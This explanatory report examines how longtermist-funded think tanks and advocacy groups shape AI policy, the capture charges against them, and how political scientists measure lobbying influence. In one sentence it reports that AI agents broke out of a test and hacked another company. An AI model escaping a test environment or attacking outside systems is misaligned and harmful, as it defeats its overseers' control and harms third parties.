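# How Much Longtermist-Funded Organizations Have Shaped Public Policy, and How This Is Measured

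## The organizations, their funders and the charge of capture

Longtermist-funded organizations are think tanks, fellowship programs, university centers and advocacy groups that receive money from philanthropists who give partly to reduce catastrophic or long-run risks. The label refers to their funding, and their staff need not be longtermists. Over the past decade these organizations have advised governments on pandemics, export controls and, above all, artificial intelligence (AI). Critics on the left and right accuse them of regulatory capture, meaning that a special interest has shifted policy away from the public interest through its own efforts. The funders reply that they pay for independent work on dangers that people across the political spectrum recognize.

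Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a leading moral priority. It developed inside effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement's ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that if we ought to ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we ought also to give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, started GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income.

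Some members then turned to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. According to Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, they reasoned that extinction would eliminate every future generation as well as the living, so preventing it should take priority over any short-term concern. Many effective altruists never shifted their focus to these risks. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has.

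### The funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, who set up a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its employees were in effect outsourced staff for the couple's foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and the new name marks an effort to advise other donors too. By September 2026 it had given away about $7 billion across all its causes, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

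Coefficient Giving (2025) ranks causes by importance, tractability (how far more money would help) and neglectedness (how little other philanthropists already spend). A funder that looks for neglected causes will often become their dominant donor, which bears on the charge of capture. AI safety is an example. The organization dates its work there to 2015 and claims to have jump-started the field. In October 2025 its staff conceded that it held a large share of the philanthropic money and asked others to join.

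Some smaller funders also recur in the policy debate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, both makes grants and campaigns in its own name. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave the institute $1 million, though its largest gift by far came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

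Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and its staff resigned that November as the exchange collapsed. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Nonprofits lost promised grants they had counted on, and some had to return money they had already received.

### The recipients and the law on lobbying

The recipients depend on this money to very different degrees. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that has worked for the US government since the 1940s, and the Center for a New American Security have many other sources of funding. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which remained its largest donor. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology fellows in government offices.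 The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, organized the May 2023 statement in which AI executives and scientists compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Coefficient Giving also supports laboratories that test AI systems and is the main funder of *Transformer*, a publication that covers AI policy.

Most of these organizations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, but lobbying may not make up a substantial part of a charity's work. A charity that elects to follow a fixed spending formula may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Charities may not take part in election campaigns. A social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its stated purpose and do some campaign work, but its donors get no deduction. Many advocacy groups therefore run both kinds of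 organization.

The tax code defines lobbying narrowly. A charity can publish nonpartisan analysis of a bill, testify at a committee's written request, and talk to agencies about regulations without any of this counting toward its lobbying limit. Private foundations such as Good Ventures pay a heavy tax on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it, but they can give general support to charities that lobby a little. Much of the activity critics have in mind is therefore legal and does not appear in lobbying disclosures.

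### The accusation from the left

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which traced Open Philanthropy's money through Horizon to more than a dozen fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also objected to a proposal then before the Senate to require a government license for companies working on advanced AI. She argued that only a few firms could meet the terms, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial and personal links to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy.

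Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected to the network's hidden backing as much as to its aim. He said legislators were hearing from people without knowing who backed them. He likened the network to the one that the former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington. He thought Congress would look at AI once and then move on, so whoever held its attention then would set the agenda. If Congress instead legislates on AI repeatedly, talk of extinction would draw much less attention away from AI's other harms.

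RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, rejected the premise, saying that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time and that RAND's rules kept funders from influencing its findings. CSET's spokesperson likewise said that its research and recommendations were fully independent. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said that many grantees did not particularly share its concern with catastrophe. He also disputed Raji's argument about licensing, saying that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems.

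The firms were split on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly in June 2023 that he opposed it because it looked like picking winners. Anthropic had closer personal ties to Open Philanthropy than OpenAI did, yet Clark was opposing a rule that Anthropic's supposed allies wanted. Critics can still argue that Anthropic would have gained from licensing, but Clark's opposition makes it hard to claim that the company was asking for it.

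Raji and Venkatasubramanian were both involved in policy. She had attended the Senate's closed AI forum, and he had helped write the White House's main statement on AI and civil rights. Groups that shared their priorities, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September. Raji complained that the other side had more money and was better coordinated.

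### The accusation from the right

Republicans also made the charge, but they alleged the opposite motive. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked the attorney general to look into whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that Open Philanthropy supports, should have registered as a foreign agent for its work on American AI policy. He worried that such groups were bringing European-style regulation into the United States.

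A year later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, widened the claim, writing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction from AI and attributes more than $1 billion of their funding to a small circle of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. As evidence that the funding had influenced public opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

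The comparison is weak evidence. The two countries differ in their press, their politics and their recent economic growth, and Sacks didn't show what Americans thought before the money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not what the billionaires talk about. A successful propaganda campaign should have left the public with the fears it was spreading. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that the organization supports nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and wants to realize its benefits.

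The attacks reached the top of the government in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, and on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Within days the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, an under secretary in the department, called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, and Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. A White House memo attacked the effective altruism movement as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to an Axios report summarized in Yáñez-Richards (2026), *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

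Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

Robinson replied on the movement's behalf that its ideas are strange enough for people to misread them in good faith, and that it should explain itself better. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledged in his interview with Smith that the EA label carries a lot of baggage, and said that many of his staff come from outside the movement. The Hindustan Times editorial *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* took the administration's hostility as a sign of EA's influence. But officials attack movements that they find useful as opponents, whether or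 not those movements have changed any law, so the hostility doesn't establish influence.

### The ties to AI companies

Much of the suspicion rests on links between Open Philanthropy and the firms that AI rules would govern. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded after Facebook. Fortune (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in 2017, and that Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Levine said the grant supported safety work and involved no equity.

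The funders have closer ties to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried's FTX later invested $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, once shared a home with her brother Dario, and now works at the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. He held no financial interest in the company and later resigned because the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

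Critics see a conflict of interest because the same people could pay to have a rule drafted and then profit from it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, called for at least full disclosure.

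In 2023 Moskovitz pledged to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Early in 2025 he and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle, in part to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents*. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so the stake could be worth up to $12 billion.

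The transfer removes the motive of private gain but leaves an institutional one, since the foundation can give away more as Anthropic's share price rises. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that money from these shares supports METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, and so compromises its verdicts. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. Berger replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving, and METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list their relationships and financial interests at least once a year and to step aside where a conflict is serious. These rules apply to staff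 and do not cover Good Ventures' own holdings.

If Coefficient Giving had a financial motive, it should also affect which groups it funds. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, says that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. But a funder that simply doubted her tactics would also have refused, so the refusal alone doesn't show a financial motive. According to a New York Times report reproduced in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control, which investors protecting a share price do not often say.

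### The charge as a chain of claims

The accusation joins five claims, and any of them can hold while the next one fails.

1. Money buys people. Grants must have paid for researchers and advisers who would otherwise have done something else. The funders hardly dispute this: Berger told Smith that institutions such as Redwood Research, which investigated the July 2026 hack for OpenAI, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".
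2. Those people gain access, meaning contact with decision-makers through meetings, hearings or staff posts. Berger himself expects regulators to hire from this pool one day.
3. Access changes legal text. Some law or order must read differently from how it would have read without them. The licensing plan that alarmed Raji had well-placed advocates in 2023, and Congress never enacted it.
4. The text changes outcomes. A president can revoke an order, an agency can decline to enforce a rule, and a company may already be doing what a new law requires of it.
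5. The change serves the funders rather than the public. Here the left and the right give incompatible accounts, with AI companies as the winners in Raji's and the losers in Sacks's. Grant records and drafting histories cannot settle the matter alone, because the answer depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects advanced AI to threaten many lives will count a reporting rule as a public good even if a billionaire paid for the memo behind it.

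## What influence means and how it is measured

To say that an organization influenced a law is to say that without it the law would have been different or less likely to pass. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in a similar way in 1957, as getting someone to do what he would not otherwise do. Since nobody can be sure what a legislature would otherwise have done, it helps to state the difference in probabilities:

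Influence = P(policy | campaign) − P(policy | no campaign)

The first term is the probability that the government adopts the policy if the group campaigns for it. The second is the probability that the government adopts it if the group does nothing and all else stays the same.

Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing with a group's campaign and a 45% chance without it. The group's influence is 15 percentage points, even if the bill fails, because the campaign still raised its chance of passing. Preference attainment compares what the group asked for with what it got. If the bill passes in the form the group wanted, its preference attainment is complete, and it would be just as complete if the same bill had passed without the campaign.

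If there were 100 such bills, each with its own campaign, about 60 would pass, and about 45 would have passed without a campaign. If no campaign defeats a bill that would otherwise have passed, then 15 of the 60 laws, or one in four, exist because of the campaigning. Crediting the campaigners with all 60 would overstate their effect fourfold, and the text of the laws doesn't show which 15 they were responsible for.

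Influence can also be negative, as when a campaign alerts opponents who would otherwise have ignored the vote. A group can also have a lot of influence while appearing to have none. If a rival's campaign would have cut a bill's chances to 20% if nobody had answered it, a group that keeps them at 45% has added 25 percentage points, even though the bill will probably fail.

The answer also depends on whose absence we imagine. If two groups press for the same rule and either would have been enough, neither has any influence by this definition, even though the rule would have failed if both had been absent. A donor who funds both can therefore have more influence than the groups have individually. A donor can also have less influence than a grantee that might have found the money elsewhere. If the group in the example had a one-in-three chance of doing so, the donor's grant would account for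 only 10 of the group's 15 points.

### Access without influence, and influence without access

Access is much easier to observe than influence because hearings and staff posts leave records. Dür and De Bièvre (2008) observed in *The Question of Interest Group Influence* that some scholars of European lobbying had studied who gets access to officials, but not the harder question of what that access achieves. An official may meet a group out of courtesy or because she already agrees with it, so the meeting may leave both probabilities unchanged.

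Groups can also influence policy without any recorded contact. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) lists four channels of influence. Groups can lobby officials directly, campaign to change public opinion, or help to choose the people who will decide. Businesses also have structural power, because officials worry about where businesses will invest. The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any change to agricultural subsidies, so the lobbies may have little need to campaign publicly.

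Interest groups can also shape a law's draft before it is published, so a researcher who sees the law pass with hardly any lobbying may wrongly conclude that they didn't matter. Dür sorted the methods scholars use to deal with these problems into process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment. He was reviewing studies of the EU, but the same methods can be used to study any government.

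### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher uses documents, press reports and interviews to reconstruct the steps between a group's request and the government's decision. The researcher works out what the group wanted, whom it reached, how officials responded, how much of the request made it into the final text and whether the group was satisfied with the result. The method produces a judgment about one decision, usually whether the group made a difference.

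Dür's main example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders. Cowles argued that the Round Table helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that committed member states to a single market. She pointed to its access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its campaign, which coincided with the revival of European integration. We would expect all of this if the Round Table was influential, but we would also expect much of it if governments already wanted a single market and found the industrialists useful allies. The method's great advantage is that a researcher who knows the case well can test such rival explanations and challenge interviewees in a way that no survey allows.

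Its weakness is that the records are incomplete. Private lobbying may go unrecorded, and a strict researcher may conclude that it didn't happen. Researchers often fill the gaps with interviews, but lobbyists are inclined to claim impact and officials to deny it. Even honest witnesses tend to remember unrelated events as a connected story.

Researchers also disagree about how to judge influence. The Oil Companies International Maritime Forum, a shipping lobby, fended off a European fund to compensate for oil spills and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. A case study nonetheless concluded that the Forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks that a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential. Neither argument settles the matter under the probability definition, which requires knowing how likely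 the fund would have been without the Forum.

Counting a group's activity is a weak way to measure its influence. Some groups lobby hard for hopeless causes to attract members or please existing ones. Nonprofits that depend on grants may have a similar reason to look busy.

### Attributed influence

The second approach is to survey groups about their own influence or one another's, or to ask outside experts. This produces a rating or ranking of the groups' reputations. Surveys are simpler to run than the alternatives, and in principle they cover every channel of influence, because respondents can take into account private contacts they know about, such as phone calls.

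The respondents have motives to misreport influence, though. Groups may exaggerate their own influence to impress members, or play it down so that nobody organizes against them. They may also understate a competitor's influence, or exaggerate it to provoke a public backlash. In European trade policy, nongovernmental organizations and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has the real influence.

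Experts are less partisan, but Dür warns that a few prominent cases may distort their view of a group's whole record. They may also repeat the conclusions of published studies or rely on common beliefs, such as the belief that big companies are powerful. An official who read Politico's 2023 investigation of Horizon's fellows may well name Horizon when asked who shapes AI policy, and her answer would then add no evidence beyond the article. Surveys also rarely show what a group changed, so a high rating may not correspond to any specific change in law.

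### Preference attainment

According to Vannoni's *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* (2016), preference attainment has become the dominant approach in the field. Researchers who use it compare what each group wanted with what the government decided, and ignore how the decision was reached. They can therefore study many decisions at once and detect the effects of lobbying that nobody saw.

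Researchers can identify the groups' preferences from interviews, submissions to public consultations, or public positions. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz used revealed preferences to place more than 2,600 American interest groups and 950 members of Congress on a single scale. Such a scale could help a researcher check whether a group's allies in Congress already agreed with it before it lobbied them.

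The spatial version of the method represents an issue as a line from 0 to 100. Let *x* be the group's ideal point and *O* the outcome. Let *R* be the reversion point, meaning where policy would stand if legislators agreed on nothing, which is usually the status quo. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, define a group's success as

*s* = |*x* − *R*| − |*x* − *O*|

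The first distance is how far policy would be from the group's ideal if nothing passed, and the second is how far it is from that ideal after the decision. A positive score means the decision brought policy closer to the ideal.

In their example, the reversion point is 20 and the outcome is 35. Group A's ideal point is 20 and group B's is 50. Both are 15 points from the outcome, so a measure of closeness alone would score them equally. The formula gives A a score of 0 − 15 = −15 and B a score of 30 − 15 = +15. This seems right, since A lost a status quo that suited it perfectly and B got halfway to its goal.

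To apply the formula, the researchers interviewed Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 and asked them to place the main groups on a line for each disputed issue. This produced 112 issues and 1,043 advocates. One issue was car tire noise. Tire and car manufacturers did not want the limits tightened, a position that matched the reversion point (0). Environmental groups wanted a maximum of 71 decibels for all passenger cars (100). The official placed the outcome three quarters of the way toward the environmental groups, so they scored +75 and the manufacturers scored −75.

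Across all the issues, citizen groups averaged about +25 and business groups about −2. Yet the typical business group's position was closer to the final outcome than the typical citizen group's, so a researcher who measured only closeness would have concluded that business was more successful. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014) compared several spatial measures in *Measuring lobbying success spatially* and likewise found that judgments of success change when the researcher takes the reversion point into account.

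But even the better formula doesn't measure influence, as Dür and colleagues acknowledge. Bargaining among the EU's institutions could in principle have produced the same outcomes without lobbying. The reversion point is where policy would be if no law passed, whereas influence depends on where policy would be if a law passed without the group's involvement. If that second point is *O′*, a spatial measure of influence would be |*x* − *O′*| − |*x* − *O*|. For example, if the tire noise decision would have been 90 had the manufacturers not lobbied, their influence would be 90 − 75 = +15, though their success score is −75. Researchers can't observe *O′*, so they measure success instead.

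The method can also understate how satisfied groups are, because those that expect to bargain have reason to ask for more than they want. *How To Measure Interest Group Influence*, a study of how Italy's professional orders resisted market liberalization in 2006, proposes quantifying influence only for groups that defend the status quo while legislators are deciding. Their ideal point is known to be the status quo, so the less policy changes, the higher their measured influence. This still credits them when a proposal fails for other reasons, and it leaves out groups that ask for new rules, as most advocates of AI regulation do.

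Counting wins can mislead as well. Dür points out that a group that gets its way on only 20% of issues is doing very well if those are the only issues it cares about. Groups with extreme positions are also hard to score. One method compares every pair of actors by whose position was nearer the final decision. Applied to the negotiations over the 1992 climate convention, it rated the United States much less influential than the EU or Japan, and only slightly more influential than the oil-exporting countries. Dür suspects this is because the method penalizes actors who start far from the outcome, however much they shift it. The Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in AI training would score badly by this method, even if it had made milder rules easier to pass.

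Dür expects process tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it, so he recommends combining methods. One existing procedure combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players and the researcher's reconstruction. He admits that combining methods takes more work, which usually means studying fewer cases, and that it is unclear what to conclude when the methods disagree.

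### Three measures of the same groups

In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) applied three measures of influence to the same organizations in Swiss energy policy, and the measures disagreed. Switzerland suits this work because it holds formal consultations on draft laws and publishes the answers. The researchers identified 740 organizations that had taken part in four consultations, invited the 680 they could reach to participate, and received 312 usable responses.

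Each organization rated its own influence on Swiss energy policy on a six-point scale and listed the organizations it considered influential. The researchers then counted how often others named each one. To measure preference attainment, they took 44 items from two consultations with multiple-choice questions and checked whether each organization's answers matched the final version that parliament passed.

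| Measure | What the researchers recorded | Result | Organizations with larger political budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived influence | Own rating from 1 to 6 | Mean 2.78, median 3 | Rated themselves higher |
| Reputation | Number of mentions by other respondents | Mean 3.2, median 0, maximum 118 | Received more mentions |
| Preference attainment | Whether parliament's text matched the organization's answer | 61% of 4,957 answers matched | Got their way slightly less often |

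The measures have very different distributions. More than half of the organizations received no mention, yet the average answer matched the law more often than not. Self-ratings were modestly correlated with reputation, but reputation was not correlated with preference attainment.

The choice of measure reversed the apparent effect of political spending on influence. The researchers asked how much each organization spent on politics, in seven bands from under 5,000 to over 1 million Swiss francs. Each higher band was associated with a self-rating about a quarter of a point higher (the reputation measure), but with roughly 5% lower odds of getting any given item (the attainment measure). Each association kept its direction among the 182 organizations that had data on all three measures. The wider research on money and lobbying success is also mixed.

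Oeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Rich organizations may have got what they wanted into the first draft, so parliament's later changes could only take things away from them. Or they may spend more on public campaigns, which was associated with lower attainment in the data. The survey and attainment results may also differ partly because the survey asked about energy policy in general, while the attainment score covered two bills. In 2021 Swiss voters rejected one of these, a revision of the law on carbon emissions, so some organizations scored points for wording that never took effect.

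### What it takes to prove capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than influence because it includes a judgment about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complain that scholars have made the charge on weak evidence. Several generations of research have shown that agencies' decisions correlate with the wishes of the industries they regulate. This correlation may reflect capture, but it may also arise because agencies legitimately represent firms along with other citizens, have good reasons to consider the firms' circumstances, or face questions on which the industry and the public want the same thing.

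Daniel Carpenter's standard asks the accuser to establish three things:

1. A model of the public interest, specific enough that others can dispute it.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the special interest.
3. Action by the interested party that was sufficient to cause the shift.

Suppose the bill with the 60% chance would require AI developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Showing that a longtermist-funded group raised the bill's chances from 45% is enough to prove influence. A critic who alleges capture must also say what the public interest required and defend that answer against people who judge AI's dangers differently.

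The critic must then show that the bill moves policy away from this benchmark and toward an outcome that benefits the group or its donors. This is difficult when the donor is a philanthropist. A regulated company's interest is usually easy to state, but Open Philanthropy's critics on the left and right ascribe opposite interests to it. Finally, the critic must show that the group's efforts were enough to cause the shift, which is hard when the bill had nearly even odds without them. The group's defenders can accept that every grant and meeting took place and still reject the charge at the first step.

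In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, published in The New Rambler Review, Philip Wallach calls the standard exceptionally demanding. He notes that Carpenter and his co-editor David Moss concede in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy. They thought the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares, came closest, but even there they found proof hard to establish.

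Capture does happen, and Moss and Carpenter describe it as "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". A critic therefore doesn't have to show that a special interest has captured an entire government, and may be able to make the case for one provision of a law but not the rest. Funding and staff lists alone are not enough to make that case for any provision.

### Selection on success

Choosing only successful cases can bias a study of influence. Suppose a donor pays for campaigns on 100 bills, each with a 45% chance of passing, and the campaigns have no effect. About 45 of the bills will pass. A journalist who investigates only those bills will find, in one case after another, a memo that proposed the rule, a meeting with the sponsor's staff and then a law. The bills that failed had memos and meetings too, but the journalist doesn't examine them.

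A researcher who studies only victories therefore cannot tell a useless campaign from an effective one. A better method is to compare the success rate of all the campaigns, including the failures, with that of similar proposals that nobody campaigned for. In the earlier example those rates are 60% and 45%, and influence is the gap between them. The comparison is fair only if the groups didn't pick bills that were likely to pass anyway, and lobbyists often have good reason to pick such bills.

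Organizations that report to donors, critics who want to expose them, and studies of who gets credit for policy change all tend to focus on laws that passed. Dür notes that academic case studies tend to cover unusually contentious decisions, which attract the most public attention, and that many don't explain why they chose their cases. Researchers who look for failures often find them. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, discussed an American study in which lobbying achieved nothing about 60% of the time. Its commentator was impressed that the other 40% succeeded, given how hard it is to change anything in Washington, but some of those successes would have happened without the lobbyists.

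The choice of cases can also hide influence. A researcher who starts from a list of the European Commission's proposals will miss every idea that lobbyists blocked before the Commission formally proposed it, and so will underestimate the lobbyists' influence. A list of American proposals would likewise omit an AI rule that an agency abandoned before publishing a draft.

The best protection is to choose the issues without regard to how they turned out. Researchers on one large American project asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had spent time on most recently, and got 98 issues. Christine Mahoney used the same question in Brussels and got 26. A researcher could do something similar for longtermist-funded organizations by listing everything they were asking for on a given date and tracking what happened to each request. A list from 2023 would have to include the six-month pause,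 which never happened, along with the reporting rules that the White House adopted.

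## What the grant data show

Grants are the first step in the chain that critics describe, and they are better documented than the later steps. Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants with the recipient, the amount and a sentence on the purpose. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies these entries, gives a count of more than 2,600 on its page *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The sums that critics quote still range from tens of millions of dollars to almost six billion, mostly because the compilers chose to count different things.

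### Building a funding series

To estimate how much longtermist money went into AI policy each year, a researcher has to decide which funders to include, which grants paid for policy work, how to date a grant that lasts several years, and how to count money that one funder passes to another.

Deciding which funders to include is harder for the smaller ones. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025, and its past grantees include the Institute for Law and AI, according to EA Forum. It also invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, so this charity has also held shares in a company that AI laws would regulate. The FTX Future Fund poses a different problem because it promised grants that it never paid, and some recipients returned what they got. Counting payments rather than announcements leaves out the unpaid grants.

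Open Philanthropy has tried to separate policy from other work on AI. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written at the end of 2020, lists 37 grants since 2015 and estimates what share of each supported AI governance. The share was above 90% for 22 grants, between 35% and 90% for four, and below 35% for the other eleven. The funder called these rough guesses. It also defined governance broadly, to include companies' norms and internal practices as well as laws. The recipients included some organizations that critics would be unlikely to call "doomers", such as the World Economic Forum and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

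The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows how much depends on the guesses. It falls in the middle band, so between $10.5 million and $27 million of it counts as governance money. That $16.5 million difference is larger than the $15.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023.

Dates matter because the biggest grants cover several years. The number of grants on Open Philanthropy's list rose from two in 2019 to seventeen in 2020, but one of the 2019 grants was $55 million to launch CSET and fund it for five years. Counting the full amount in 2019 makes that year's funding look much larger and the following years' smaller than if it were spread evenly, at $11 million a year.

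Money that passes through more than one organization is easy to count twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund, and the fund passes $8 million to a think tank, adding both grants gives $18 million, though the donor gave only $10 million. The same mistake is easy to make with Open Philanthropy's grants, because it recommended grants that Good Ventures then paid, and both published them. Good Ventures lists two grants to GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) that total $2,995,207. A listing by Open Philanthropy shows a single grant of $2,500,000 to GovAI, with the same purpose and almost the same wording. The single grant may well be one of the two, in which case adding up all three would overstate GovAI's funding by $2.5 million.

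With these decisions made, the funding for any year is

Policy funding = Σ (grant × policy share ÷ years covered)

where the sum runs over all grants active in that year and leaves out transfers between funders. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11,510,081 over two years from 2025. If all of it paid for policy work, the grant adds about $5.8 million to each year's total.

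### Which organizations count

The researcher also needs a rule for deciding how closely an organization must be tied to longtermist funders. A workable rule has three tiers:

- Mainly funded: the organization gets more than half its income in a given year from longtermist funders.
- Partly funded: it gets some grants from them but most of its income elsewhere. Only the grants count.
- Linked only through people: it gets no such grants, but its donors, board members or staff have ties to the funders.

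The table applies the rule to some of the larger policy grants, on the assumption that longtermist funders supply most of the income of CSET and the three smaller groups. It leaves out many grants, including Open Philanthropy's further gifts to RAND since 2023 and grants to the Center for a New American Security and the Simon Institute, a Geneva group that works on international AI governance.

| Tier | Organization | Amount | Running total |
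|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly funded | CSET ($55 million, then $42 million) | $97.0 million | $97.0 million |
| Mainly funded | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | $108.5 million |
| Mainly funded | GovAI (two grants) | $3.0 million | $111.5 million |
| Mainly funded | Safe AI Forum (two grants) | $1.2 million | $112.7 million |
| Partly funded | RAND ($5.5 million and $10 million in 2023) | $15.5 million | $128.2 million |
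| Linked only through people | Public First, a super PAC (gift from Dario Amodei) | $1.0 million | $129.2 million |

The total under the loosest tier is only about 15% higher than under the strictest. The classification of CSET matters far more. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but may not have supplied more than half of its funding. If CSET counts as partly funded, the strict total drops from $112.7 million to $15.7 million.

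The total grows much faster if the researcher counts whole budgets instead of grants. RAND's budget, for example, includes a great deal of public money. Attributing that money to Moskovitz and Tuna would make them look like the sponsors of research that federal agencies ordered and paid for.

Scholars have also drawn the boundary by purpose. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, include any actor that tries to reduce extreme risks from AI through private philanthropy. This leaves out grantees, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that work on other problems. But they admit that separating the sector from the older field of AI ethics oversimplifies, because people in both worry about privacy, deception, lost jobs and independent auditing. A think tank that publishes on all of these could be placed in either.

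### Coefficient Giving's totals for 2025 and 2026

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its highest annual total and over 50% more than in 2024. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. Grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger gave no figure for AI policy.

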